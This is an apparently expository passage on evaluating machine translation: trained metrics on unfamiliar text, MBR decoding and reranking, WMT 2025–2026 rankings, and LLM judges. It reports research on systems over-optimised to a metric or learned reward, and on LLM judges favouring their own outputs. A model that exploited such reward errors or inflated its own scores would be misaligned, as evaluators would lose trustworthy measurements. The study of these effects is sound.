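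Comparing COMET's correlation on medical text directly with its correlation on WMT text would be misleading, because one set of translations may be easier to rank. In the medical data, 72% of segments had no errors, against 45% in the WMT data, but the segments with errors were worse, with an average penalty of 7.6 points against 4.1. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over the average of three string metrics (BLEU, chrF and TER, which counts edits). This assumes that string metrics work about equally well on any subject, which is plausible because nobody fitted them to a particular subject.

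By this measure, the trained metrics lost much of their lead on medical text, and some fell behind the string metrics. BERTScore and Prism, which use neural networks but aren't trained on ratings, showed no such loss. COMET still had the highest correlation with human ratings on the medical data, so it would have been the best choice for a developer of medical translation software, though with a smaller advantage than WMT's results suggested.

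Two further experiments suggest that the training on ratings is the cause. In one, the researchers retrained COMET with different numbers of passes over WMT's ratings. It was weak on medical text at every stage, and more passes did not make it much worse, so it had not lost an earlier ability to judge such text. In the other, they gave the network underlying both BERTScore and COMET extra training on medical text, which improved BERTScore but not COMET.

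Adding 1,000 medical ratings to COMET's training data raised its segment-level Kendall correlation on medical text from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. At the earlier pace of 49 seconds per rating, 1,000 ratings take about 14 hours. A company that translates medical texts every day could manage that, but it would have to repeat the work for each new subject. The study covers only one unfamiliar subject, and it scored single sentences, so it does not show whether system rankings also agree less with human judgement on such text.

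### Languages without ratings

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, for Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages in the 2025 test with the least available text. It left out the other metrics, including trained ones, because nobody had established that they were reliable for these languages.

However, a language missing from the ratings is not always a problem. De Gibert and de Gibert (2026), in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, tested COMET and MetricX on Esperanto, which does not appear in either metric's human ratings. Three systems translated 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto. One annotator for each direction picked the best and worst of the three translations of each sentence. The table shows how often each metric ordered a pair of translations as the annotator did.

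| | Spanish to Esperanto | Esperanto to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52% | 67% |
| chrF++ | 56% | 67% |
| COMET | 60% | 71% |
| MetricX | 66% | 71% |

Each direction had only about 290 pairs, so a 4-point lead could easily be chance. MetricX's 10-point lead over chrF++ for translation into Esperanto is harder to dismiss, though it depends on a single annotator's preferences.

The networks inside both metrics had been trained on plenty of Esperanto text before they were trained on ratings, since the language ranks 75th by share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. About 80% of its vocabulary also comes from Romance languages, which the networks handle well. De Gibert and de Gibert suggest that this helped the metrics apply what they had learned from other languages. Two other differences from WMT 2025 may have mattered. The test used single sentences rather than paragraphs,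 and all three systems had been trained on translated text rather than on a metric's scores. The Esperanto result is therefore evidence against the idea that trained metrics fail on every language without ratings, but we can infer little from it about Maasai.

### Translations in the wrong language

Some translation systems at WMT 2025 wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script. They produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Annotators often scored these translations near 0.

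Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could find the translations that a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they chose the cut-off score that gave the highest F1, the same average of precision and recall that BERTScore uses. They compared the metrics with a second annotator who had rated the same translations.

| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
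| Second annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| COMETKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| MetricX-25 | 77% | 37% | 49% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Source-only sentinel | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The sentinel reaches 76% on Arabic even though it gives every translation of a source the same score, so the metrics' Arabic figures are less impressive than they look. So many of the Arabic translations were disastrous that a program could do well by flagging nearly all of them. Lavie and colleagues also chose the cut-offs using the human scores, which gave the metrics an advantage that no user would have.

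COMETKiwi compares the output with the source, but its input doesn't include the name of the language the user asked for. A fluent Modern Standard Arabic translation may convey everything in the English source, so it can score well even if the user asked for another variety of Arabic. MetricX-25 does receive the name of the target language, but this evidently didn't prevent the same problem.

Copying the source is a different kind of failure, and the larger model COMETKiwi-XL did penalize it. When Kocmi and colleagues gave it the untranslated source in place of a translation, the average score fell from 0.55 for human references to 0.23. When they replaced the first half of each reference with the matching half of the source, the score was 0.38, slightly lower than when they deleted that half (0.41).

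A separate language-identification program can catch much of this, although such programs also make mistakes. The one Kocmi and colleagues used often mistook Serbian in Latin script for Croatian or Bosnian, but identified it correctly once they converted the text to Cyrillic.

### How developers tune systems to a metric

Unfamiliar text makes a metric less accurate by accident, but tuning a translation system to raise its metric score does so systematically, because tuning favours translations that the metric overrates. Developers commonly tune systems this way in one of three ways.

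One is reranking candidate translations with a reference-free metric, as described earlier.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does something similar with a metric that needs references. Since no human reference exists for a new text, each candidate serves as a reference for the others. If u(c, c′) is the metric's score for candidate c with c′ as the reference, the system keeps the candidate with the highest average:

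score(c) = the average of u(c, c′) over the candidates c′

Suppose that in three candidate translations the committee "rejected", "turned down" and "accepted" the proposal. A metric might score "rejected" against "turned down" at 0.9, "rejected" against "accepted" at 0.7, and "turned down" against "accepted" at 0.5. Excluding self-comparisons, the averages are 0.8 for "rejected", 0.7 for "turned down" and 0.6 for "accepted", so the system keeps "rejected". The method picks the translation closest to the consensus, which will include any mistake that most of the candidates share. It also takes more computation than reranking, because 128 candidates require 128² = 16,384 comparisons instead of 128 scores.

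The third way is to use the metric during training. The system translates a text, the metric's score serves as a reward, and training makes high-reward translations more likely. The tuned system then doesn't have to produce many candidates for each text.

These methods are common. Of the 36 teams that entered WMT's 2025 translation task, 11 reported using MBR decoding and nine mentioned using quality estimation separately.

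All three methods can improve translations, because a good metric's score reflects quality. But the score also contains error, and choosing the highest score favours candidates that the metric greatly overrates. In this invented example, a developer reranks four candidates with metric X. Metric Y comes from the same family and makes similar but smaller errors.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
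|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 70 | 74 | 78 | 72 |
| Error of metric X | +9 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Score from metric X | 79 | 72 | 77 | 73 |
| Score from metric Y | 76 | 73 | 78 | 72 |

Metric X overestimates the quality of the four candidates by less than 2 points on average. But the reranker keeps candidate 1, the worst of the four, and reports its quality as 79 instead of 70. A developer who checks the result with metric Y gets 76, which is still 6 points too high. With more candidates, it is more likely that at least one gets a score that is much too high.

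### Evidence from summaries and translations

The best-known early demonstration is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a neural network to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would choose. They then used its predictions as the reward for training a summarising system, and varied how far training could move the system from its starting point. People liked the summaries better after a moderate amount of optimisation. With more, the predicted preference kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

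The same study also optimized for ROUGE by generating many summaries and keeping the one with the highest score. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the trained network. String metrics are therefore no safer to optimize for than trained ones, although few developers now tune to them.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR decoding to diagnose metrics. If MBR decoding selects translations that a metric overrates, those translations should show which errors the metric misses. They applied this method to COMET for English and German and found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Training it on additional artificial examples of such errors did not fully remove the weakness.

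Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured how far the bias spreads from one metric to others. For each source text in 14 language pairs, they sampled 128 translations from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used several metrics to choose among them. They compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most probable next word each time. Each row of the table is a way of choosing the translation, and each column is a metric used to score the result. Higher scores are better except on MetricX, which counts errors.

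| Chosen by | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 | 25.8 |

Every metric in the table except BLEU gives its best score to the translations selected using that metric. BLEU is an exception only because the table omits the translations selected using BLEU, which scored 27.1. The bias also extends across metrics, since xCOMET, which comes from a different company, scores translations selected using MetricX higher than greedy ones, while BLEU falls by 8 points. A developer who tuned to MetricX and checked the result with xCOMET would conclude that the system had improved.

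Kovacs and colleagues found that human raters disagreed with the metrics. They collected MQM ratings for 400 source texts in each of six language pairs, with the same person rating every translation of a given text. Translations chosen using a single metric were rated no better overall than greedy ones. One possible reason is that MBR decoding favours candidates that are fluent but inaccurate. Several earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by MBR decoding or reranking, so the method does not always fail. But the study does undermine the common assumption that a developer can avoid the bias by tuning to one metric and evaluating with another.

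Combining metrics worked better. In the most successful version, each of about a dozen metrics ranked the 128 candidates, and the system kept the candidate with the best average rank. The group included trained, embedding-similarity and string metrics, so a candidate could not win just because one metric overrated it. Raters judged the results significantly better than those from greedy decoding.

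*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) found that generating more candidates generally improves translations but also makes the overfitting worse. The overfitting appeared in every variant of MBR decoding tested, and in summarisation as well as translation.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT 2025

WMT's organisers used an automatic ranking to choose which of the 2025 systems to send to human annotators. They knew about the bias towards tuned systems and tried to limit it by averaging five scores for most languages. These came from the trained metrics MetricX-24, xCOMET-XL and COMETKiwi-XL, and from GPT-4.1 and Command A as judges.

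Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, came first in this automatic ranking for every language pair but one. The human ranking was quite different, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs that people rated. The table compares the two systems on translation from English. In the automatic ranking, 1 is the best score. Human scores run from 0 to 100, and the final column counts the human reference as one of the entries.

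| | Automatic: Shy | Automatic: Gemini | Human: Shy | Human: Gemini | Shy's human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2–4 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 | 11–16 |
| Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 94.9 | 19 |

Kocmi and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference. Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained with two rewards, xCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge running on DeepSeek V3. The automatic ranking used neither, but it included metrics closely related to each. Averaging five metrics gave little protection because most of them belonged to families that the system had learned to score well on.

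The Arabic row combines this problem with the previous one. COMETKiwi-XL gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.658 and GPT-4.1 only 0.534, while people gave them 3.2 and 77.0. The most likely reason is the dialect, since systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic. Bhojpuri is the only pair for which the automatic ranking did not put Shy-hunyuan-MT first, and that ranking used chrF++ alone. But chrF++ did not reliably fix the problem, because it also determined the ranking for Maasai, where it put Shy-hunyuan-MT first and people put it sixth.

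Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system after tuning, though the automatic scores made it look better than it was. Among systems with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, people rated it best in 10 language pairs, and for Chinese it beat Gemini.

Lavie and colleagues estimated how much tuned systems had distorted the comparison of metrics. They recalculated how well the metrics agreed with human judgements of whole systems, using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

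| | All systems | Without systems probably tuned to a metric |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

COMET-22's gap to chrF shrinks from 8 points to less than 2, so tuning accounts for most of its poor result on whole systems. But COMET-22 does not regain the clear lead over string metrics that it had in earlier years. Lavie and colleagues did not repeat the calculation for single segments, so it is unknown how much tuning contributed to that result.

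The sentinel's gain is more puzzling, because nobody tunes a translation system to a sentinel. But the sentinel was trained on the same kind of ratings as COMET, so its gain suggests that tuned systems had picked up wording that past raters liked, and that a metric can score such wording highly without checking the source.

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. Kovacs and colleagues found that a related metric can share the bias, so that advice looks like a minimum. WMT went further for its 2026 translation task. The year before, systems that metrics had excluded from human evaluation kept their automatic rank as the official result. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system that year, with no preselection by metrics.

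### Choosing references with a metric

Tuning can cause problems even when nobody is trying to win a ranking. WMT had no human references for 10 of the language pairs in its 2026 task. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) tried to build substitutes by choosing the best machine translation of each document. Seven models, under various prompts, produced up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents in 16 language pairs. Their first selector ranked the candidates by MetricX-24 and by COMETKiwi-XL and kept the one with the best average rank.

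A language-identification program then reported that 154 of the chosen documents were in the wrong language. Nine of these were correct Indonesian that the program mistook for Malay, which leaves 145, or 4.4% of the total. For English to Kazakh, 54 of 198 choices were in the wrong language, 51 of them in Russian. For Belarusian, the figure was 63 of 198, mostly in Ukrainian. Each of these languages has a neighbour with far more training text. The candidates usually included a correct translation, but the metrics scored fluent Russian slightly above correct Kazakh.

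Kanojia and colleagues tried three remedies.

| Method | Documents flagged as the wrong language |
|---|---|
| Original selector | 154 |
| MBR decoding among the top three candidates | 87 |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 19 |
| Penalty for the wrong language | 0 |

MBR decoding helped only partly, because several models had made the same mistake and their translations raised each other's scores. GPT-5.5 corrected nearly everything, and 18 of the 19 remaining cases were the Indonesian artefact. But it rewrote more than 98% of the documents to repair fewer than 5%, and two earlier prompts had left more than 20 documents in the wrong language.

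The penalty works during selection. For each document, the selector converts a candidate's MetricX error x into a standardised score, using the average μ and the standard deviation σ over all candidates for that document:

F = (μ − x) / σ

If the identification program reports that a candidate is in the wrong language with confidence p, the selector subtracts 3p from the candidate's score F. Suppose the target language is Kazakh, and a Russian candidate has F = 1.6 while a Kazakh one has F = 1.5. If the program is 98% sure that the first is Russian, its score drops to 1.6 − 2.94 = −1.34, and the Kazakh translation is chosen. The penalty raised the average MetricX error by only 0.05 points on a 25-point scale, and without it 162 documents would have been in the wrong language. However, the identification program made mistakes, so the selector also penalised correct Indonesian translations.

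The penalty solved the language problem but not the more general problem of choosing well among usable translations. On WMT's 2025 data, the three metrics Kanojia and colleagues considered each matched human judgements on only 56% to 58% of translation pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 2026 human evaluation confirmed the weakness. Translations the selector kept from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within 2 points of the strongest systems on the 100-point scale, but those it kept from an open model specialised in translation scored 14 to 17 points worse. Kanojia and colleagues had already warned that some of the candidate systems might have been tuned to the same families of metrics used to choose among them.

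The machine-made references still worked well for comparing systems. On the 1,363 segments that also had a human translation written from scratch, Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF against each kind of reference. The Kendall correlation with the human raters' ranking was 0.83 for the machine-made references and 0.82 for the human ones. However, the machine-made references favoured GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23% of them. It got the highest chrF score of the systems ranked against them, but human raters placed it eighth.

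## Language models asked to grade text

An LLM judge, usually a model such as GPT or Gemini, grades a text according to written instructions and returns a score or a verdict. It needs no training on human ratings. The user can specify criteria in the instructions that a trained metric would have to learn from examples, such as the translation's dialect or level of formality.

### How to ask for a grade

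The simplest way to grade text with a language model is to prompt it for a score. In 2023 Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann published GEMBA, one of the first LLM judges for translation, which gives the model the source, the translation and, if there is one, a reference. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) uses this type of prompt without a reference and asks for a score from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar").

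Prompts for grading text can be very plain. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tried six kinds of prompt for WMT 2026 and chose one that requires no list of errors or justification. They used GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and sent up to 20 segments per request. Scoring the whole test set took 68 million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and 11 million output tokens.

A judge can also list errors in the manner of MQM. Kocmi and Federmann's second metric, GEMBA-MQM, has GPT-4 mark errors and their severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026), in *CompactQE*, combine a direct score and an error list in one prompt. In outline, it contains:

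1. The model's role, which is to check translations between two named languages.
2. An instruction to score the translation from 1 to 100, or 0 if it is in the wrong language.
3. An instruction to write a corrected version, leaving good text alone.
4. An instruction to list the corrected errors as critical, major or minor, each with its type, the faulty words, a replacement and a short description.
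5. Three worked examples from different language pairs, with scores of 82, 45 and 100.
6. The source and the translation to grade.

For the committee translation with "accepted", a good reply would give a low score, correct the sentence and list one critical error, with "rejected" as the replacement. Prompts like this one need proofreading. The "corrected" translation in its German example still contains the stray English word "involvement".

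Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, split translation grading into three requests to GPT-4.1 mini. For accuracy, the model receives the source and the translation. For fluency, it receives only the translation, so that errors of meaning do not affect the judgement. For consistency, it receives the whole translated document and checks whether each name or term keeps the same form. Each error is given a severity from 1 to 4, and the score is the negative sum of the severities. In early runs the model counted "um" and "uh" in transcribed speech as errors, so they added a rule to ignore these words. The consistency check changed 10% of the scores but did not change the overall ranking of systems.

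In a pairwise comparison, the model sees two translations of the same source and names the better one or declares a tie, so it doesn't have to decide how a translation scoring 82 differs from one scoring 85. Wu, Troshin and colleagues used comparisons to choose among eight candidate translations in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026). Comparing every pair in both orders takes 8 × 7 = 56 requests per source text, whereas scoring each translation directly would take eight.

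A rubric states the criteria or the meaning of each grade. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a judge that gives separate grades from 1 to 5 for translation quality and for following instructions, with 4 as the pass mark. TransRubric, the judge in *Hy-MT3*, checks a translation for faults such as omissions and wrong terminology, rates their severity and gives a score from 0 to 100.

### Results at WMT 2026

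WMT asked participants who could not score all 21 language pairs to prioritise eight: Czech to German and Vietnamese, Chinese to Japanese, and English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Indonesian and Northern Sámi. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results for these pairs from the organisers' findings paper, subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". Some of these results are below.

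| | Kind of metric | Single segments | Whole systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge, no reference | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge, no reference | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | String | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | LLM judge, no reference | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Trained | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
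| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Trained, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The figures for whole systems are soft pairwise accuracies. The figures for single segments are Pearson correlations between the difference in two translations' human scores and the difference in their metric scores, calculated over pairs that an annotator saw on the same screen.

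The two leading judges needed no reference and beat every conventional metric at both levels. But the judge built on Llama 3.3 70B scored below chrF on average, so the model matters at least as much as the method. The prompt seems to matter less, since TransRubric averaged 0.832 on Gemini 3.6 Flash and the organisers' own judge averaged 0.830 on the same model.

In 2026, Gemini led chrF by 0.135 on single segments but by only 0.034 on whole systems. In 2025, LLM judges were strongest on whole systems, as Lavie and colleagues found, and GPT-4.1 trailed chrF on single segments. Part of this reversal could come from the new statistic. A judge is wrong under the accuracy measure WMT used in 2025 whenever it ties two translations that people scored even one point apart, while the 2026 correlation has no separate penalty for ties.

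Other evidence suggests that the improvement is real. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) applied the older accuracy measure to 24,000 segments in 10 languages that the company Cohere had paid people to rate. GPT-5.4 with a GEMBA prompt reached 50.6%, compared with 44.9% for xCOMET-XL and 43.7% for spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words. Asking GPT-5.4 for separate fluency and adequacy scores and averaging them raised its accuracy to 51.0%.

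### References made from machine translations

The string metrics' 2026 results depend on the cheaper references that WMT (2026) had announced, which were either post-edited or automatically selected machine translations. Kim and colleagues list a post-edited human translation for four of the eight priority pairs (German, Vietnamese, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic), so the other four probably had automatically selected references.

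The committee example shows why this could matter. Suppose the editor starts from "On Friday the committee turned down the proposal". The editor has nothing to correct, so this sentence becomes the reference and gets a BLEU score of 1. The incorrect "The committee accepted the proposal on Friday" and the correct "The committee rejected the proposal on Friday" both score 0. If the editor instead starts from the sentence with "accepted" and changes only the verb, to "rejected", the incorrect translation scores 0.49 and the correct sentence with "turned down" scores 0. A post-edited reference therefore favours the system that supplied the draft and any other system that uses similar wording.

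If the drafts come from good systems, this bias may still lead to roughly the right ranking, as it did in Kanojia and colleagues' test of machine-made references.

chrF's agreement with human judgement on whole systems rose from 0.789 in 2025, when the references were mostly written from scratch, to 0.890 in 2026, with new references. That rise shouldn't be credited to the references, because COMETKiwi, which doesn't use them, rose more, from 0.526 to 0.724. The languages, translation systems and human rating method also changed. The new references evidently did not ruin string metrics, but it is still unclear whether they helped or harmed them.

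### Small open models

Many companies cannot send confidential documents to an outside provider for grading. Guttmann and colleagues therefore tested open models small enough to run on a company's own consumer-grade hardware. They used WMT's 2025 ratings for Czech to German, English to Italian and English to Ukrainian. Agreement with these ratings is again measured by soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems and by pairwise accuracy with calibrated ties for single segments.

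| | Whole systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| GEMBA-MQM V2 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL (30 billion parameters) | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| COMET-22 (without Italian) | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| EuroLLM (9 billion) | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| MetricX-25, no reference | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Qwen and Gemma ranked systems nearly as well as the large commercial judges, but on single segments they were well behind even COMETKiwi. A system's score averages about 200 segments, so a judge's random errors largely cancel out. A developer could therefore use either model to choose between two systems, but a translation agency could not use them to decide which paragraphs need an editor.

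The small models' error lists were even less reliable. For the same Czech to German translations, Qwen reported 44,099 errors and Gemma 12,467. Guttmann and colleagues deleted duplicates and errors whose quoted words did not occur in the translation, which removed half of Qwen's list. The overlap with human error marks, measured by F1, was then 10% for both small models and 18% for Gemini 3 Flash. Two human annotators overlap by only 30% to 37%, so a very high score would be unrealistic.

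*TQLite* (2026) found that other Qwen 3 models also marked too many errors. The models did poorly with the GEMBA-MQM prompt, which calculates the score from the marked errors. Guttmann and colleagues instead used the score that Qwen gave directly, which ranked systems well. The models and test sets differ, but the results suggest that a model can give useful overall scores without being able to mark individual errors correctly.

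### Summaries and open-ended answers

G-Eval, which Yang Liu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2023, brought LLM judges to summarisation. The prompt describes a quality such as coherence and a scale from 1 to 5. The model first writes out steps for the evaluation and then grades the summary by following them. The final score is an average over the possible grades s, weighted by the probability p(s) that the model assigns to each:

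score = Σ p(s) × s

If a model gives grades 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so the researchers estimated them from 20 replies. On SummEval, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the experts' ratings of individual summaries, a large improvement on earlier metrics but still only moderate agreement.

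Judges have a clearer advantage when good answers can differ in meaning. In the earlier example of the movie invitation, a judge could give either reply a good grade. *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (2026) describes a judge for such answers, run on Gemma 4. It grades each answer from 1 to 5, states whether it is acceptable and gives a short reason. Its instructions put the user's explicit requests first, such as the language, format and length.

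*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng and colleagues (2023), is the best-known test of language models as judges of open-ended answers. When GPT-4 compared two chatbots' answers, it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It was much worse at checking mathematics, misjudging 70% of a small set of comparisons when given an ordinary prompt. The error rate fell to 15% when GPT-4 first solved each problem itself and then used its solution as a reference.

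High average agreement with human judgement can hide particular weaknesses. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) lists several that researchers have found in LLM judges, including position bias, a preference for their own output and scores that change with the prompt.

### Position and length

Wu and colleagues measured position bias on translations from WMT 2025. For each of about 200 English sources, they had models compare eight translations in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Their prompt told the model to ignore the order and length of the translations. The table shows results for English to Chinese, with the models answering directly instead of reasoning first.

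| | Verdicts that changed with the order | Kendall correlation with people | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5% | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.3% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| COMETKiwi-XXL | 0% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

An instruction to ignore the order is evidently not enough. The standard remedy is to run both orders and combine the results. If S[i, j] is 1 when translation i wins in first position against j, −1 when it loses and 0 for a tie, then

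score of i = Σ S[i, j] − Σ S[j, i]

where both sums run over all the other translations j. A judge that always picks the first translation gives S[i, j] = 1 and S[j, i] = 1, so the two cancel and the pair counts as a tie. This removes the bias but also wastes the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about half its verdicts this way, which lowered its Kendall correlation because that figure is based on single pairs. Its Spearman correlation, based on the ranking of all eight translations, held up much better, since each translation still had some useful comparisons with the other seven.

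Even the best judges usually failed to pick the candidate people rated highest. With eight candidates, a random choice would match it about 12.5% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched it 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian. Wu and colleagues compared their pairwise judges with trained metrics but not with the same models giving direct scores, so the advantage over trained metrics may come from the models rather than from comparing in pairs.

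People seem less prone to this bias. When Zouhar and colleagues showed annotators several translations side by side, a translation's position on the screen hardly affected its score.

Length is a greater problem for open-ended answers than for translations, because a judge can compare a translation's length with the source, and an error-listing prompt can count anything extra as an addition. Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. Stronger models seem to resist crude padding, but the test does not cover answers that are long-winded in less obvious ways.

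### A judge's own output

Zheng and colleagues also compared chatbots' win rates under human and LLM judges. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when humans were, and Claude v1's won about 25% more often when Claude v1 was the judge. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. The comparison with human verdicts is essential because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right.

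More recent scores in *Hy-MT3* fit the same pattern. Its TransRubric scores average grades from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. Among models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first on general translation with 94.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 91.8. With an OpenAI model as the judge and a GEMBA prompt, Claude led DeepSeek's model by 83.3 to 82.7. DeepSeek's model may have favoured its own translations, but the two prompts also differ. Without human ratings of these translations, nobody can tell which order is correct.

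A judge might also score machine-like wording higher in general. Kim and colleagues' judge gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3 and human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3. These averages cover different languages, but in the two language pairs that had both kinds, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, the post-edited translation ranked 1st and the one written from scratch ranked 15th. Kim and colleagues suggest that post-edited translations may be more polished, or that the judge may penalise the freer choices of someone who translates from scratch.

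The usual precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the systems it grades, or to average the scores of judges from several families. Neither helps if all the families favor the same style. A direct check is to have people grade a sample. For translations of ancient Pali texts, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* used LLM judges to label 3,000 items and compared their labels with the authors' own on 500.

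Training a system to score well with an LLM judge brings back the problem that trained metrics have. Kocmi and colleagues used an LLM judge's scores as the reward for their translation model. Adequacy improved, but translations into a few languages with little training data got worse, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. They fixed this by training the model further on pairs of better and worse translations.

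### Coarse scores and changing models

LLM judges tend to return the same few numbers. Guttmann and colleagues found visible gaps in the scores of every LLM they tested, whereas trained metrics produced a smooth spread. If people score three translations 84, 88 and 93 and a judge gives all three 85, the judge gets all three pairs wrong under the accuracy formula that counts ties. No threshold can recover the order, because the judge's three scores are identical.

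Human scores also cluster on round numbers, and the 2026 rating scale moves in steps of 5 by design. Averaging several replies is one remedy. GEMBA-MQM V2 grades each segment ten times, which also reduces random variation but costs about ten times as much. G-Eval gets a similar effect from a single reply by weighting each possible score by its probability, if the provider reveals the probabilities.

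Changing the model is harder to deal with, because the same prompt can then score text differently. When Wu and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share of English–Chinese verdicts that depended on the order fell from 51% to 14%, and the Kendall correlation with human judgements more than doubled. The change was an improvement, but scores from before and after it are not comparable.

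Kim and colleagues specify a dated version of GPT-4.1 mini and set its temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so the scores are repeatable for as long as the provider offers that version. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model such as Gemma 3, which removes the dependence on a provider, but Gemma 3 scores single segments less accurately.

A test of agreement with human ratings also applies only to the model tested. Kocmi and colleagues checked their prompt against human ratings with GPT-5.4, then ranked translation systems with GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is probably at least as good, and it did very well at WMT 2026. But a developer who switches to a new model before anyone has tested it is relying on premise 4, much like one who uses a trained metric on unfamiliar text.

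## MAUVE: measuring how far machine text is from human text

MAUVE compares a collection of machine texts with a collection of human ones. An LLM judge, by contrast, can grade a story without a reference but grades one story at a time. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed MAUVE for open-ended generation, in which a language model continues a short prompt. In their experiments with web text, the prompt was 35 tokens long and the finished text could be up to 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words.

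As with the chatbot replies, a single reference is little help because good continuations can differ in meaning. One prompt opens a blog post about sorting a mother's stash of fabric, and the writer could go on to recommend storage boxes or complain about moths. Pillutla and colleagues therefore treat the human texts as a sample of how people write and measure how closely the machine texts, as a group, resemble that sample, instead of pairing each output with a reference.

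### Implausible text and missing text

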